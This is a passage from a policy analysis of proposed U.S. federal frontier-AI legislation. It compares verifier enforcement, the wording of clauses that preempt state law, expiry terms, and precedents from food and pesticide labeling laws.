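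If the developer said it would do nothing and the verifier called this inadequate, the developer would still have met every deadline. The next regular report might not come until September. Publicity could embarrass the company into fixing the filters, and the verifier's opinion might help someone who later sued. The Under Secretary could order another assessment, but would have clear authority to order the repair only if the bill's "minimum requirements" for frameworks covered adequacy.

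| Text | Inadequate safeguards, no immediate danger | Immediate danger of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| GAAIA | Verifier recommends corrections; developer must respond but has no clear duty to make them | Verifier tells federal and participating state attorneys general within 7 days, if the developer has broken the verification rules |
| FRONTIER Act, July | As in GAAIA, plus a public summary | Verifier tells the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours; the Secretary may suspend or restrict the model |
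| ARI | Government may penalize the developer; work stops while a mitigation is in dispute | Officials may order a halt, subject to court review |

GAAIA's emergency process was also too narrow. A verifier had to refer a case to the attorneys general only if the danger came from a violation of section 112, which mostly requires developers to hire the verifier, give it access and file reports. A developer could have done all of this and still had a dangerous model. Fathom described the process more broadly, as covering any system that posed an imminent threat. The FRONTIER Act largely matches that description, because its test is whether the model itself poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

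The Commerce Secretary could then issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, followed by a renewable 90-day final order. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day. Fathom asked for more tools to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

The bill's definition of "imminent" might already provide one by accident. The term means a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk is any foreseeable and material risk of the listed harms. Read literally, this would cover almost any serious weakness in a model already in use, including the faulty filters. A court might reject that reading because it makes the word "imminent" nearly redundant. Congress should define the emergency power narrowly. It should also add a separate power to order corrections by a deadline, with a right of appeal, because an official who can only suspend a model or do nothing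 may wait too long to act.

No Illinois agency has explicit power to define adequate safeguards by rule, so an audit that finds fault would probably matter most as evidence in a later lawsuit.

### Compulsory for catastrophes, voluntary for other harm

Since June 2026, Fathom has favored compulsory checks for catastrophic risks and voluntary ones for ordinary harm to people and property. The compulsory checks would cover recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

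The division makes sense because the case for compulsion depends on the size of the harm. Customers can choose not to buy an uncertified chatbot, but people who live near a chemical plant have no way to avoid the risk that someone uses a model to attack it. Ordinary harms are also more varied, so a single compulsory standard would fit them poorly.

One safeguard often covers both kinds of harm. If a filter misses requests for destructive code, a criminal could use that code to ruin a $50 million warehouse or shut down a power grid. A compulsory check would have to test that filter anyway, so the voluntary tier would add little protection against cyberattacks. It would help more with problems that rarely become catastrophes, such as bad medical advice.

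Fathom acknowledged in June that a competitive market suits the voluntary tier better than the compulsory one. A month later, its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, praised the FRONTIER Act for creating a competitive market of verifiers for catastrophic risks. The June position is more convincing. Competition can improve testing methods, but when developers must buy a check they may not want, verifiers can also compete by making it less demanding.

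Congress would also need to decide whether the same firm may do both compulsory checks and voluntary certification. If a developer could hire its compulsory verifier for voluntary certification too, it could use that payment to reward leniency, even if the government had assigned the verifier and paid for the compulsory checks from a fund.

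## Wording the clause that displaces state law

The designs trade federal duties on developers for limits on states, and they set those limits in four ways: Ball's list of subjects, GAAIA's ban on regulating an activity, Bullock's one-to-one preemption and ARI's compliance equivalence.

| Method | Operative words | What states lose |
|---|---|---|
| List of subjects (Ball) | States may not "adopt or enforce" laws that impose "new substantive obligations on AI developers" in four subjects | Rules on how developers build, test or release models, if they concern pricing, discrimination, disclosure or mental health |
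| Activity (GAAIA) | States may not "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model | Rules on what developers do before they deploy a model |
| One-to-one (Bullock) | A principle without set wording | Rules on subjects that the federal law also regulates |
| Compliance equivalence (ARI) | Federal compliance satisfies a state duty if the federal duty covers "the same conduct" and is "at least as protective" | The power to make a compliant developer meet an equivalent duty twice |

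The FRONTIER Act combines the first and third methods. The U.S. House of Representatives text uses Ball's phrases "adopt or enforce" and "new substantive obligations", but replaces his four subjects with transparency, auditing and incident reporting, the three that the bill regulates.

### What each method covers

A clause that lists subjects states may not regulate can displace different laws than a clause that bars them from regulating an activity. Ball's draft would displace a state rule requiring developers to train chatbots to discourage compulsive use, because its definition of mental health includes compulsive use. A state could still require developers to keep medical records out of their training data, since that rule regulates training but concerns none of the draft's four subjects. GAAIA would probably displace both rules.

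A list lets legislators see what they are giving up, but it requires them to predict which state laws will cause trouble. Ball's list, from October 2025, does not clearly include audits, which Illinois had made mandatory by the following summer.

GAAIA avoids that problem by covering every subject at once. The White House justified drawing the line at development by calling it "an inherently interstate phenomenon", according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. A company trains a model once for the whole country, while a school or hospital uses it in a particular state.

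It is hard to decide where development stops, a question that American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also raised. GAAIA defines development as what a developer does with a model "prior to its deployment", including training, fine-tuning and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. But developers keep training models after releasing them. If a state ordered a developer to retrain a chatbot that had already harmed people, the state could argue that GAAIA does not displace the order because the retraining would take place after deployment. The developer could reply that the retrained version is a new model that it has not yet deployed. Congress should specify whether an update counts as a new model.

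Ball's draft and the FRONTIER Act both let states regulate companies that deploy AI, as long as the rules impose no duties concerning how developers build or release models. A related problem is that the largest developers also run their own chatbots. A state could regulate OpenAI as the operator of ChatGPT but not, on the listed subjects, as the company that trained the model behind it, and many rules could fit either description.

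Compliance equivalence avoids these boundaries but requires comparing each state duty with its federal counterpart. Suppose a state requires developers to hire a private auditor every year, and federal examiners already check the same safety practices. A developer would argue that the federal examination satisfies the state law. The state could answer that hiring an auditor and admitting a federal examiner are different conduct. ARI does not specify who would settle such disputes. The federal regulator could publish a list of the state duties it considers equivalent, which states and developers could challenge in court. Without a list, developers would learn whether federal compliance satisfied a state duty only when a state sued them.

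ARI's method also benefits the public because it exempts developers from the state duty only if they comply with the federal one, so a state could still act against a company that ignored both. Under the other methods, a state cannot enforce its rule even against a developer that is breaking the federal one, although the House texts let state attorneys general opt in to federal enforcement.

A simple federal floor is similar but gives developers less, because they would have to meet federal and state duties separately even where they were identical. The July text of the FRONTIER Act bars new state duties on its three subjects, even stricter ones, so it is not a floor. The November revisions would create a floor only if the final text let states add stricter duties. The final text could also include ARI's equivalence rule, which would spare developers duplicate filings.

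ARI might accept a federal ceiling, even though its blueprint would let states go further. In an earlier statement of minimum conditions for a federal law, ARI accepted preemption limited to the specific function Congress takes over, such as testing for catastrophic risk. It also suggested that states could give up some authority over cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. A strong one-to-one bill might meet those conditions.

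### How courts read the trigger phrase

The words that connect a state law to the preempted subject can matter as much as the subject itself. Bullock ranks three phrases by breadth. "Relating to" is the broadest because it covers any state law that refers to the subject or has a connection with it. "Expressly regulates", from the federal law on spam email, is much narrower. It displaces a state law only if the law's text names and regulates the subject. GAAIA's "specifically regulating" falls somewhere between them, and no existing preemption statute uses it.

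The Supreme Court has read "relating to" broadly in the airline law of 1978. In *Morales v. Trans World Airlines* (1992), it held that states could not use their ordinary consumer protection laws, which applied to every industry, against misleading fare advertisements, because the advertisements related to airline rates.

The table applies each phrase to four hypothetical state laws, assuming that the forbidden subject is the development of AI models and that the federal act has no exceptions:

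| State law | "Relating to" | "Specifically regulating" | "Expressly regulates" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers must remove instructions for self-harm from training data | Displaced | Displaced | Displaced |
| Nobody may offer minors a chatbot unless the model refuses to give such instructions even with its outside filters turned off | Displaced | Probably displaced | Survives |
| Nobody may offer minors a chatbot that gives such instructions, and an outside filter is enough to comply | Probably displaced | Probably survives | Survives |
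| A general fraud law, used against a developer that lied about its training methods | Possibly displaced | Survives | Survives |

The second law is the hardest to classify. It regulates what a company offers to the public and never mentions training, but in practice a developer could comply only by changing how it trains the model. Bullock expects courts to look at what such a law does as well as how the state describes it.

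The main precedent is *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law barred states from adding their own requirements for how slaughterhouses operate. California prohibited slaughterhouses from processing animals that could not walk, and also from selling the meat. The state defended the second rule as a restriction on sales, which take place after slaughter. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this argument, reasoning in a passage Bullock quotes that the sales ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses" about how to operate. Otherwise, a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat from those that disobeyed.

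An AI developer could make the same argument about the second law in the table. If a state can ban the sale of models trained in a way it dislikes, it can control how models are trained by regulating only their sale. But the Court distinguished state bans on slaughtering horses for food, which keep the animals out of slaughterhouses altogether. By analogy, a state that barred companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 16 would have a better defense, because the ban would close that market however the models were trained.

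The federal meat law is an imperfect precedent for GAAIA. Its preemption clause is broader, as Bullock acknowledges, because it bars any state requirement that adds to or differs from the federal ones. GAAIA also expressly exempts state laws "applicable to activities occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model, as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*, and a court would have to give that exception some effect. DLA Piper read the draft as leaving laws on companion chatbots unaffected, while Bullock thought it might displace some of them if developers could comply only through training.

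Summaries of the bill don't resolve the disagreement. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Lori Trahan's office says the clause would displace laws "specifically targeting" development. That phrase suggests a test based on the legislature's aim, but the bill uses "regulating", which could make the test depend on a law's effect. Mollenkamp, reporting for CQ-Roll Call, described the preempted laws as "related to AI development", which would be much broader still in a statute.

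Congress could avoid most of this uncertainty by writing the test into the bill. For example, the clause could displace a state law only if a developer cannot comply without changing how it trains or tests a model before release. The third law in the table would clearly survive that test, because a developer could comply by adding an outside filter. Courts would still decide some technical disputes about whether a filter works, but they would know which test to apply.

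### Whether existing laws count as "new"

Ball's draft bars states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations", but does not define "new". A court could read the word in at least three ways:

- An obligation is new if the state adopted it after the federal act. Existing state laws would then survive, and the ban on enforcement would apply only to laws that states passed in defiance of the act.
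- An obligation is new if it takes effect after the federal act, even if the state adopted it earlier. If Congress acted in March 2027, a state duty already in force would survive, but one scheduled to begin in 2028 would not.
- An obligation is new if it goes beyond what ordinary law, such as fraud law, already required. Existing AI statutes could then fall too.

In Hyperdimensional, Ball described the draft as preventing states from having such laws "enacted" during the three years, which fits the first reading. But his essay would not bind a court, and the draft itself also bars enforcement. A developer would argue that Congress included the enforcement ban to stop existing laws.

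The problem is more serious in the FRONTIER Act because the sponsors copied the wording for a different purpose. The *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois statutes as the clause's targets, and all three were already law when the sponsors introduced the bill. On the first reading of "new", the bill would leave all three in force and stop only later state laws, so developers would face federal duties on top of their existing state duties.

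The sponsors clearly want more than that. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, promises "a uniform national standard" on the bill's three subjects. But courts start with the words of a statute and give little weight to a sponsor's summary. Even under the first reading, the clause would stop the other 47 states from passing frontier laws, so a judge would not have to adopt the broader reading to give the clause a purpose.

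GAAIA avoided this difficulty by providing that a state may not "continue in effect" a law, which means the state must stop applying the laws it already has. The FRONTIER Act could use that phrase or cover obligations adopted "before, on or after" the date of enactment. If Ball wants to block only future laws, the draft should refer to laws adopted after that date.

Congress could also tell courts how to resolve any ambiguity, and ARI wants them to favor state authority. Courts once tended to do this on their own, but in a 2016 case about Puerto Rico's debts, the Supreme Court declined to presume against preemption when a statute has an express preemption clause. ARI's rule would restore the presumption for frontier AI. But it would not be a good substitute for defining "new", because it would favor the reading that defeats the sponsors' stated purpose.

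### Matching the clause to the federal rules

Bullock's basic argument for one-to-one preemption is that Congress should know what will replace a state law before removing it. A more comprehensive federal system could justify broader preemption, though even federal regulation of nuclear power leaves many state laws about nuclear plants in place.

GAAIA does poorly on this test because its disclosure and verification duties apply to developers of frontier models, but its preemption clause covers the development of "any" AI model. A state could lose a rule about training a small model that screens job applicants, even though no duty in the frontier provisions would apply to that model. Bullock thought most AI safety advocates who opposed GAAIA would support it or become neutral if its sponsors could show that it displaced only the state frontier laws and similar later laws.

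The FRONTIER Act is a much closer match, but not an exact one. Its preemption clause protects any company that "builds, designs, codes, produces, trains, or owns" an AI model, even if the model is too small for federal duties to apply. The hypothetical developer from earlier, which trained a strong model for $60 million using fewer than 10^26 operations, would owe no federal duties. If a state lowered its own threshold to cover that developer, the developer could argue that the federal act forbids the change.

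The state would have a good reply on transparency and audits. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a risk from a *frontier* model, so on a literal reading a smaller model cannot pose one, and a state rule about it falls outside those two subjects. But this argument would be awkward for the state, which would have to deny that the model poses a catastrophic risk in the federal sense while regulating it for that kind of danger.

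The incident-reporting subject is broader. It covers reports to a state about "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", whether or not the incident involves a frontier model or threatens a catastrophe. If a state wanted the developer of a small diagnostic model to report errors that injured patients, the developer could argue that the FRONTIER Act bars the requirement, even though the act would not require a federal report. Its heading refers to "frontier AI", which might persuade a court to read the subject more narrowly, but it would be safer to put that limit in the text.

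The bill also makes an exception for state laws "specifically relating to the protection of minors". "Relating to" is a broad phrase, and using it in an exception preserves more state law. A state could therefore require developers to publish tests of how their chatbots respond to children who talk about self-harm. Ball's draft might displace the same requirement on two grounds, disclosure and mental health.

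A clause that followed Bullock's principle more exactly could read: "While a duty under section 4 or 5 applies to a developer, no State may enforce against that developer a requirement to disclose, audit or report the same matter." This would displace a state duty only where the same company owed a federal duty on the same matter. The developer of the diagnostic model would get no protection because it would owe no federal duty. A leading laboratory would not have to follow a stricter state deadline for a report it already owed the Under Secretary.

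Supporters of a single national rule would object that states could still fill every gap Congress left. For example, a state could require a full safety framework from a small frontier developer that owes only transparency and incident reports under federal law. Congress may have exempted that company from the framework requirement on purpose, to keep its costs down. If so, Congress can expressly bar states from imposing the requirement themselves. Bullock accepts this kind of deliberate decision not to regulate.

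#### The case for a wider pause

Ball replies that Congress cannot match preemption to a federal policy it is not ready to write. Ball concedes Bullock's point that preemption works best where people agree on the right rules, and that no such agreement exists for AI. But Ball favors a pause partly because of this uncertainty, since states know no better than Congress which rules will work. Ball expects the number and variety of state laws to distract developers and eventually limit the technology, even if the laws do not conflict.

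Bullock agrees that early rules can become hard to remove and that a polarized Congress may fail to displace bad state laws one at a time. But Bullock points out that most state AI bills never pass, and that the laws in effect in late 2025 placed no significant burden on developers. Ball's evidence of federal agreement about the danger is thin. It comes mainly from a bipartisan House task force, and the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium is at least as good a guide to what Congress thinks.

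A broad pause would also weaken Congress's bargaining position. Developers have reason to accept federal duties in exchange for preemption, but they have less reason to accept them later if Congress grants preemption first. Ball's draft partly avoids this problem by including disclosure duties and ending the pause after three years, when developers would have to bargain again.

Bullock worries less about the state laws GAAIA would have displaced in 2026 than about the laws states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029. If models become more dangerous in those years, legislatures may be willing to adopt protections that had no chance before. A pause on state laws based on the technology's immaturity would then block states from acting while the evidence was arriving.

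The uncertainty Ball describes is a good reason to be cautious about telling developers how to train models, but a weaker reason to displace state rules on pricing or discrimination that have no federal substitute, because Congress would be guessing which rules the country can do without. One-to-one preemption requires less guessing. Its drawback, which Bullock openly accepts, is that some bad state laws will take effect before Congress acts.

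### When preemption begins and ends

The gap between state and federal duties could last even longer for safety frameworks than for incident reports. The FRONTIER Act gives its preemption clause no separate start date, so the clause would presumably apply from enactment. Large developers, however, would have a year to publish their first federal frameworks and hire compliance auditors. If Congress enacted the bill on July 1, 2027, and courts read "new" to include existing laws, state framework duties would lapse that day, and their federal replacements would not be due until July 1, 2028. ARI would let states keep their full authority until Congress both enacts and implements a strong federal system.

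A court could also strike down the federal duties after they take effect. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* warns that nothing in the FRONTIER Act ties preemption to the duties that justify it. If a trade group persuaded a court that compulsory transparency reports violate the First Amendment, developers might escape the federal duties while states remained barred from imposing their own. State disclosure laws might fail for the same reason, but the ban would also cover state requirements for audits and incident reports, which might survive. A clause that preempts state law only "while" a federal duty applies would close both gaps.

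The designs differ most in how they end:

| Design | What expires | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | Preemption, after three years | Disclosure duties |
| GAAIA | Preemption and independent verification, after three years; possibly the transparency duties too | Whistleblower protection; possibly the transparency duties |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Nothing | Preemption and federal duties |
| ARI | The whole federal system, after nine years unless Congress renews it | State laws |

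It is unclear whether GAAIA's transparency duties would have expired. Broadband Breakfast reported that they would, along with the audits and the preemption. The summary from Lori Trahan's office mentions an expiry date only for the preemption. But it also omits the expiry date that the draft sets for independent verification, so the lack of one for transparency is weak evidence that those duties were permanent. The same summary lists funding for CAISI only through 2029, so the agency might have lacked the money to enforce even permanent duties.

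When the preemption in Ball's proposal expires, developers would lose their protection from state law but keep their duties, so they would probably ask Congress for an extension. Legislators could then demand something in return, such as outside audits. If Congress did nothing, the states would benefit because their laws would no longer be preempted.

In practice, Ball's pause could last longer than three years because it stops states from adopting laws as well as enforcing them. If it expired on July 1, 2030, a state whose legislature meets from January to May could not pass a bill until early 2031, and the bill might not take effect until January 2032. Ball could shorten the delay by letting states pass laws during the pause that take effect when it ends. The draft should also state that any existing laws it suspends automatically become enforceable again.

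If all of GAAIA's frontier duties expired with its preemption, developers would lose their protection from state law and their federal obligations on the same day. States with suspended laws could enforce them again, but people in other states might have no state law to replace the federal protections. Licensed verifiers would also lose their guaranteed customers, and a firm might hesitate to hire expensive specialists if the law requiring its services could expire after two years. If the transparency duties survived, the result would be closer to Ball's proposal.

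Under ARI's plan, the effect of expiry would depend on what states had done in the meantime. If most had passed no frontier laws, developers would benefit from letting the federal system lapse and might lobby against renewal. If many had passed strict and conflicting laws, developers would want to keep the equivalence rule and might support renewal. ARI would have the Government Accountability Office review each part of the system before it expires, so Congress would have evidence when it decided. But if Congress deadlocked after nine years, the federal examinations would end even if it had not judged them a failure.

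No part of the FRONTIER Act expires, as ARI complained, so developers would keep their protection from state rules if Congress did nothing. Permanence is less harmful here than it would be under GAAIA, because the bill's narrow scope would still let states regulate most uses of AI. But if the federal rules became outdated, a state could not add a missing audit or disclosure duty. If preemption alone expired on a fixed date, developers would have a reason to help update the federal rules, and the existing rules would stay in force in the meantime.

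## Food and product labeling laws as precedents for a single disclosure rule

Congress has replaced state disclosure rules with a federal one before, as it did with food labels. If five states each required a different label, a company selling one kind of cracker nationwide would have to print five versions of the box or fit all five labels onto one. An AI developer likewise trains one model and offers it everywhere, so food labeling seems a natural precedent.

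Fu and Phillips-Robins draw on two food laws in their history of preemption. In 1990, Congress displaced state nutrition labels and required demanding federal ones. In 2016, it displaced a Vermont law on genetically modified (GM) food in favor of a much weaker federal standard. The two laws preempt state rules in similar words but differ in what companies had to disclose, when states lost their own rules, and who could enforce the federal ones.

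### Nutrition labels

By the late 1980s, food production was a national industry and many states were considering their own labeling bills. Manufacturers feared having to follow many different state rules and lobbied Congress to preempt them. The George H.W. Bush administration doubted that preemption was necessary, and state leaders worried that federal rules would be weak and federal enforcers far away. According to Fu and Phillips-Robins, the administration accepted preemption after legislators wrote tough rules that states could enforce but not change.

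The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 required most packaged foods to list the serving size, the calories and the amounts of nutrients such as saturated fat, sodium and sugars. It also allowed labels to call a food "low" in fat or "light" only as federal regulations defined those words. A company could generally claim that a nutrient affected a disease only if there was "significant scientific agreement" among qualified experts.

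In exchange, states could no longer "establish under any authority or continue in effect" a nutrition labeling requirement "that is not identical to" the federal one. States therefore can't require stricter labels, but they can copy the federal rule into their own laws.

Congress also limited what states lost:

- State nutrition labels stayed in force until the federal regulations took effect.
- The federal rule exempted restaurants, so states could still require nutrition information there. In 2010, Congress extended the preemption to chains with 20 or more locations, when it gave them a federal menu rule.
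- States could still require warnings about the safety of a food or ingredient.
- A state could ask the Secretary of Health and Human Services to exempt one of its rules. The rule had to meet a particular need for information without unduly burdening interstate commerce or putting any food in breach of federal law.

The act also addressed agency delay by giving the Secretary 12 months to propose regulations and 24 months to finish them, after which the proposed version would automatically become final. According to notes in the U.S. Code (2023), companies had to switch labels in the spring and summer of 1994, about three and a half years after Bush signed the act. States could enforce their own nutrition labeling rules in the meantime.

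Under the 1990 act, a state can sue in its own name over mislabeled food within its borders, after giving the federal government 30 days' notice. If federal officials start an enforcement action within those 30 days, the state must wait until 90 days after the notice. It cannot sue while they are diligently prosecuting a case in court or once they have settled, but it has a right to join the federal court case.

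The act left most state food laws alone, and the argument over uniformity is now about those laws. CHLPI (2026), a health law center at Harvard, describes dozens of states proposing or enacting laws that ban additives, require warnings about certain dyes or make companies report ingredients that federal regulators have not reviewed. Industry groups want the Food and Drug Administration to be the exclusive regulator of ingredients and labels. A narrow AI bill could lead to a similar dispute. Developers that had won a single disclosure rule would probably go back to Congress if states began regulating how they train models.

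### Labels for genetically modified food

In 2014, Vermont enacted a law requiring food producers to label genetically modified products. Some supporters hoped it would lead to changes in the law well beyond the state. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Vermont's law requiring GMO labels could trigger nationwide rules* (2014) quoted Colin O'Neil of the Center for Food Safety, who suspected that federal regulators would not let a patchwork of state laws last much longer. Connecticut and Maine had passed laws that would take effect if enough other states acted, and about half the states had bills or ballot initiatives pending.

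The scientific case for these labels was weaker than the case for nutrition labels. Fu and Phillips-Robins recount that experts broadly agreed GM foods posed no additional risk, and that many people thought prominent labels would confuse shoppers. Companies therefore objected to both Vermont's requirements and the prospect of many different state rules. Vermont's law took effect in July 2016, and less than a month later President Obama signed the law establishing the *National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (2016).

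That law has two preemption clauses. The first bars states from imposing a disclosure rule on foods the federal standard covers "that is not identical to the mandatory disclosure requirement under that standard". The second is broader and bars "any requirement relating to the labeling of whether a food" or seed is genetically engineered. It applies to restaurant meals and seeds, although the federal standard requires no disclosure for either. In 1990, by contrast, Congress left restaurants to the states because it was not regulating them itself.

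The broader clause also took effect at once, before any federal rule existed:

- July 29, 2016: Obama signed the law, and states lost the power to require GM labels.
- July 29, 2018: The Secretary of Agriculture's deadline for writing the federal rule passed.
- December 21, 2018: The department published the Agricultural Marketing Service's *National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (2018). More than 112,000 people and groups had answered its initial questions.
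- January 1, 2022: The rule became fully mandatory.

For almost five and a half years, no state could require a GM label, and the federal government did not fully require one either. Under the 2016 law, a proposed rule did not automatically become final if the department was late.

The federal standard was also weaker than Vermont's. A manufacturer can choose between text, a symbol and a digital link, such as a QR code beside the words "Scan here for more food information", with no mention of genetic modification. Congress ordered a study of whether shoppers could use such links, and the department concluded that shoppers would not have adequate access under ordinary shopping conditions. It still kept the links, because it thought the statute required them, and added a text-message option. It also exempted foods if refining had left no detectable modified genetic material. According to Food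 Dive, this exemption benefited chips, sodas and other products made with highly refined corn oil or sugar.

#### The lawsuit over the federal rule

Grocery retailers and advocacy organizations sued the department in July 2020. One of them, Natural Grocers, had 162 stores in 20 states and was paying to identify GM foods itself because the labels missed so many. In *Natural Grocers v. Rollins* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that the department had misread the statute, which covers food that "contains" modified material. A food can contain such material even when a particular test fails to detect it. The court let the department keep the word "bioengineered", which some shoppers found less clear than "GMO", but ordered the lower court to set aside the QR-code and text-message rules for the future.

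Haynes Boone's *Court Orders January 2028 Deadline for Bioengineered Food Disclosure Rule Changes* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the lower court ruled that the two disclosure options and the exemption for undetectable material would lose effect on January 1, 2028. The court refused the department's request to wait until 2029. By late August, the department had not sent a proposed replacement to the White House budget office for review. After Vermont lost its law, shoppers will thus have waited more than eleven years for the labels that, as the courts read the federal law, Congress promised in exchange.

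The 2016 law lets federal officials audit the records of a company that omits the label and publish a summary, but it sets no fine and forbids recalls over a missing label. It also preserves "any remedy created by a State or Federal statutory or common law right". The Genetic Literacy Project's *Ambiguities remain as USDA and FDA set to draw up new GMO labeling law* (2017) expected states to have wide discretion over remedies, so the same missing label could expose a company to different liability in different states. States cannot, however, require companies to disclose more than the federal rule does.

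### The wording of other label laws

Packaging, cigarette and pesticide laws show three other ways to make labels uniform:

| Federal law | What states may not require | What states can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fair Packaging and Labeling Act of 1966 | Labels on the quantity in a package that are "less stringent than or require information different from" the federal ones | Require the same information under rules at least as strict |
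| Cigarette labeling law of 1965, amended in 1969 | Any other health statement on a package, or advertising rules "based on smoking and health" | Adopt advertising rules for other reasons |
| Pesticide law, as amended in 1972 | Labels "in addition to or different from" the federal ones | Restrict the sale or use of a pesticide |

Federal meat and poultry laws use nearly the same phrase as the pesticide law. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Can Vermont's GMO labeling bill stand up to legal challenge?* (2014) therefore concluded that federal law already preempted Vermont's rule for foods containing meat or poultry.

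Courts have argued for decades over how the cigarette and pesticide clauses affect injury lawsuits, but the wording also affects what legislatures can require. If a federal AI law used the packaging wording, Illinois could probably demand a safety framework earlier than Congress did but not add new subjects to it. Whether the cigarette law's advertising clause displaces a state rule depends on the state's reasons for adopting it. An AI law displacing rules "based on catastrophic risk" might spare an identical disclosure rule that a state adopted to prevent consumer fraud, which would encourage legislators to describe their purposes carefully.

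The pesticide approach could surprise developers most, because a state that can't change a pesticide's label can still ban the pesticide. Under the same division of authority, a state could not require additions to a developer's safety framework but could ban sales of the model. Developers that want uniform access to the national market would need the federal law to preempt state sales bans as well as state disclosure rules.

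### How well the comparison fits AI

Labeling laws play a limited part in the argument for AI preemption. Fu and Phillips-Robins use them mainly to explain when Congress preempts state law and what makes a compromise possible. The first steps they propose for AI include developer transparency, but they do not apply the food laws to summaries of training data or notices on AI-generated content.

Other writers prefer different precedents. Frazier and Thierer (2025), in *1,000 AI Bills*, recommend the Copyright Act of 1976 and the Telecommunications Act of 1996 as models. Thierer (2025) cited food and drug safety law in testimony to a House subcommittee (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*), but he quoted its clause on medical devices, which face much more than a labeling rule. Bullock finds railroads, nuclear power, telecommunications and the internet in most historical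 studies of AI regulation. The Center for American Progress (2025) offers as a model the Clean Air Act, which sets a federal floor.

Food labeling laws would be a better precedent for notices on AI-generated content than for safety frameworks. A notice is attached to each image or video, as a label is attached to each food package. If one state required a particular symbol in the corner of every synthetic image and another required a sentence there instead, a company might have to make two versions and guess where each viewer lived. A training-data summary, which California requires under a separate law from its rule on AI-generated content, is closer to a safety framework because the developer writes it once and posts it online.

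An online document also has no space limit, unlike a food label. If one state requires a developer's criteria for halting training and another requires its security plan, the developer can publish both in a single framework. Extra requirements are therefore less burdensome than they would be on a food label, as long as they don't contradict each other.

#### Where differing state rules would still cost money

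Deadlines are usually the easiest difference to handle. If California allows 15 days for an incident report and New York allows 72 hours, a developer can send both reports within 72 hours. It loses the extra time California allows for investigation, but it investigates only once. Incompatible formats take more work, because staff have to rearrange the same facts for each state and check that the versions agree.

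Differing state definitions can be expensive if they require different tests. Suppose three states each require a developer to measure whether a model helps people plan a biological attack, but one specifies novices, another graduate students, and the third a different set of tasks. The developer would need three studies instead of one. If each study costs $500,000, the two extra studies add $1 million per model. That is less than 1 percent of the cost of a $140 million training run, but 1.25 percent of annual revenue for the small frontier developer with $80 million in sales. Ten incompatible state tests would add $4.5 million, or nearly 6 percent of that developer's revenue.

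Audits could multiply in the same way. Frazier and Thierer warned in May 2025 that if several states copied New York's RAISE bill, AI laboratories would need different auditors in different states, using different metrics. The version they criticized required annual third-party inspections, but the law New York enacted does not, so the predicted duplication has not happened. Their concern still supports uniform audits and tests more than uniform publication, because a developer cannot reuse one state's audit in another state that requires a different method.

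Congress could reduce much of this cost without displacing whole laws. Thierer wants NIST and CAISI to help develop common definitions for AI subjects that Congress leaves to the states. States could ignore voluntary definitions, so Congress could displace only those state definitions and test methods that differ from the federal ones. Illinois could then still require an audit that Congress had not, but the auditor would use the same measurements as everyone else.

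#### Facts and safety warnings

Nutrition labels help shoppers partly because every company uses the same units. A shopper can compare the sodium in two soups, and neither company can decide what "low" means. AI safety frameworks lack such shared definitions, as xAI's promise of "acceptable" risk showed. A federal AI law modeled on the Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 would define such words for the whole industry. If the law only required every developer to publish a framework, readers still couldn't compare them.

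The act's treatment of safety is harder for supporters of preemption to use. Congress made the nutrition facts uniform but let states require safety warnings, and frontier disclosures are mostly about safety. A defender of preemption could answer that a warning on a package tells a shopper about a known danger, whereas a framework explains how a company manages dangers that may never appear. That difference is real, but Congress also had a simpler reason to spare safety warnings in 1990. The act did not regulate them, which supports one-to-one preemption but little more.

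State enforcement would also be harder for AI than for food. A state official can buy a can of soup and have a laboratory measure the sodium, but cannot buy an unreleased model or tell from a published framework whether the developer ran the tests it describes. Giving state attorneys general the right to sue would accomplish little unless they could also obtain incident reports, audits and unredacted frameworks.

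### Lessons for a federal AI standard

The nutrition law is the better precedent for a strong federal replacement, and the GM food law shows how a weak one can leave the public with less than a single state had required. The July text of the FRONTIER Act borrows from both patterns:

| Question | Nutrition labels, 1990 | GM food labels, 2016 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal duties | Detailed and demanding | Weaker than Vermont's | Close to the state laws, including Illinois's audits |
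| When state rules lapse | When federal regulations take effect | At enactment | Apparently at enactment |
| Gap before the federal duty | None for nutrition labels | Almost five and a half years | Up to a year for safety frameworks, if the bill displaces existing laws |
| State enforcement | States can sue after giving notice | States keep their own remedies | Attorneys general can opt in under federal regulations |

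The bill is closer to the 1990 bargain in substance but to the 2016 one in timing. Besides keeping state duties in force until the federal ones apply, Congress could copy the rule that made proposed regulations final if the agency missed its deadline. That rule works only if the agency proposes something, so a safer bill would include a complete default framework requirement that takes effect if the Under Secretary does nothing. Congress could perhaps take this default from California's law.

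Fu and Phillips-Robins also draw on the Vermont case to suggest when Congress should override a single state. They argue that the state's rule should be unusual and badly designed, and that it could realistically become the national standard in practice. Illinois's audit requirement is unusual and vaguely worded, but the FRONTIER Act's sponsors have largely copied it. The act would spread the strictest state's idea nationwide, whereas in 2016 Congress replaced the strictest state's rule with a weaker one.

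They also infer from Vermont's law that Congress can act quickly if a state goes too far. Congress acted less than a month after the law took effect, but more than two years after Vermont enacted it. That delay mattered less because companies could use the two years to lobby before they had to comply. Illinois also leaves time, since its audits do not begin until 2028. This weakens the case for a broad pause on state laws that nobody has written yet, although a more divided Congress might not act as quickly.

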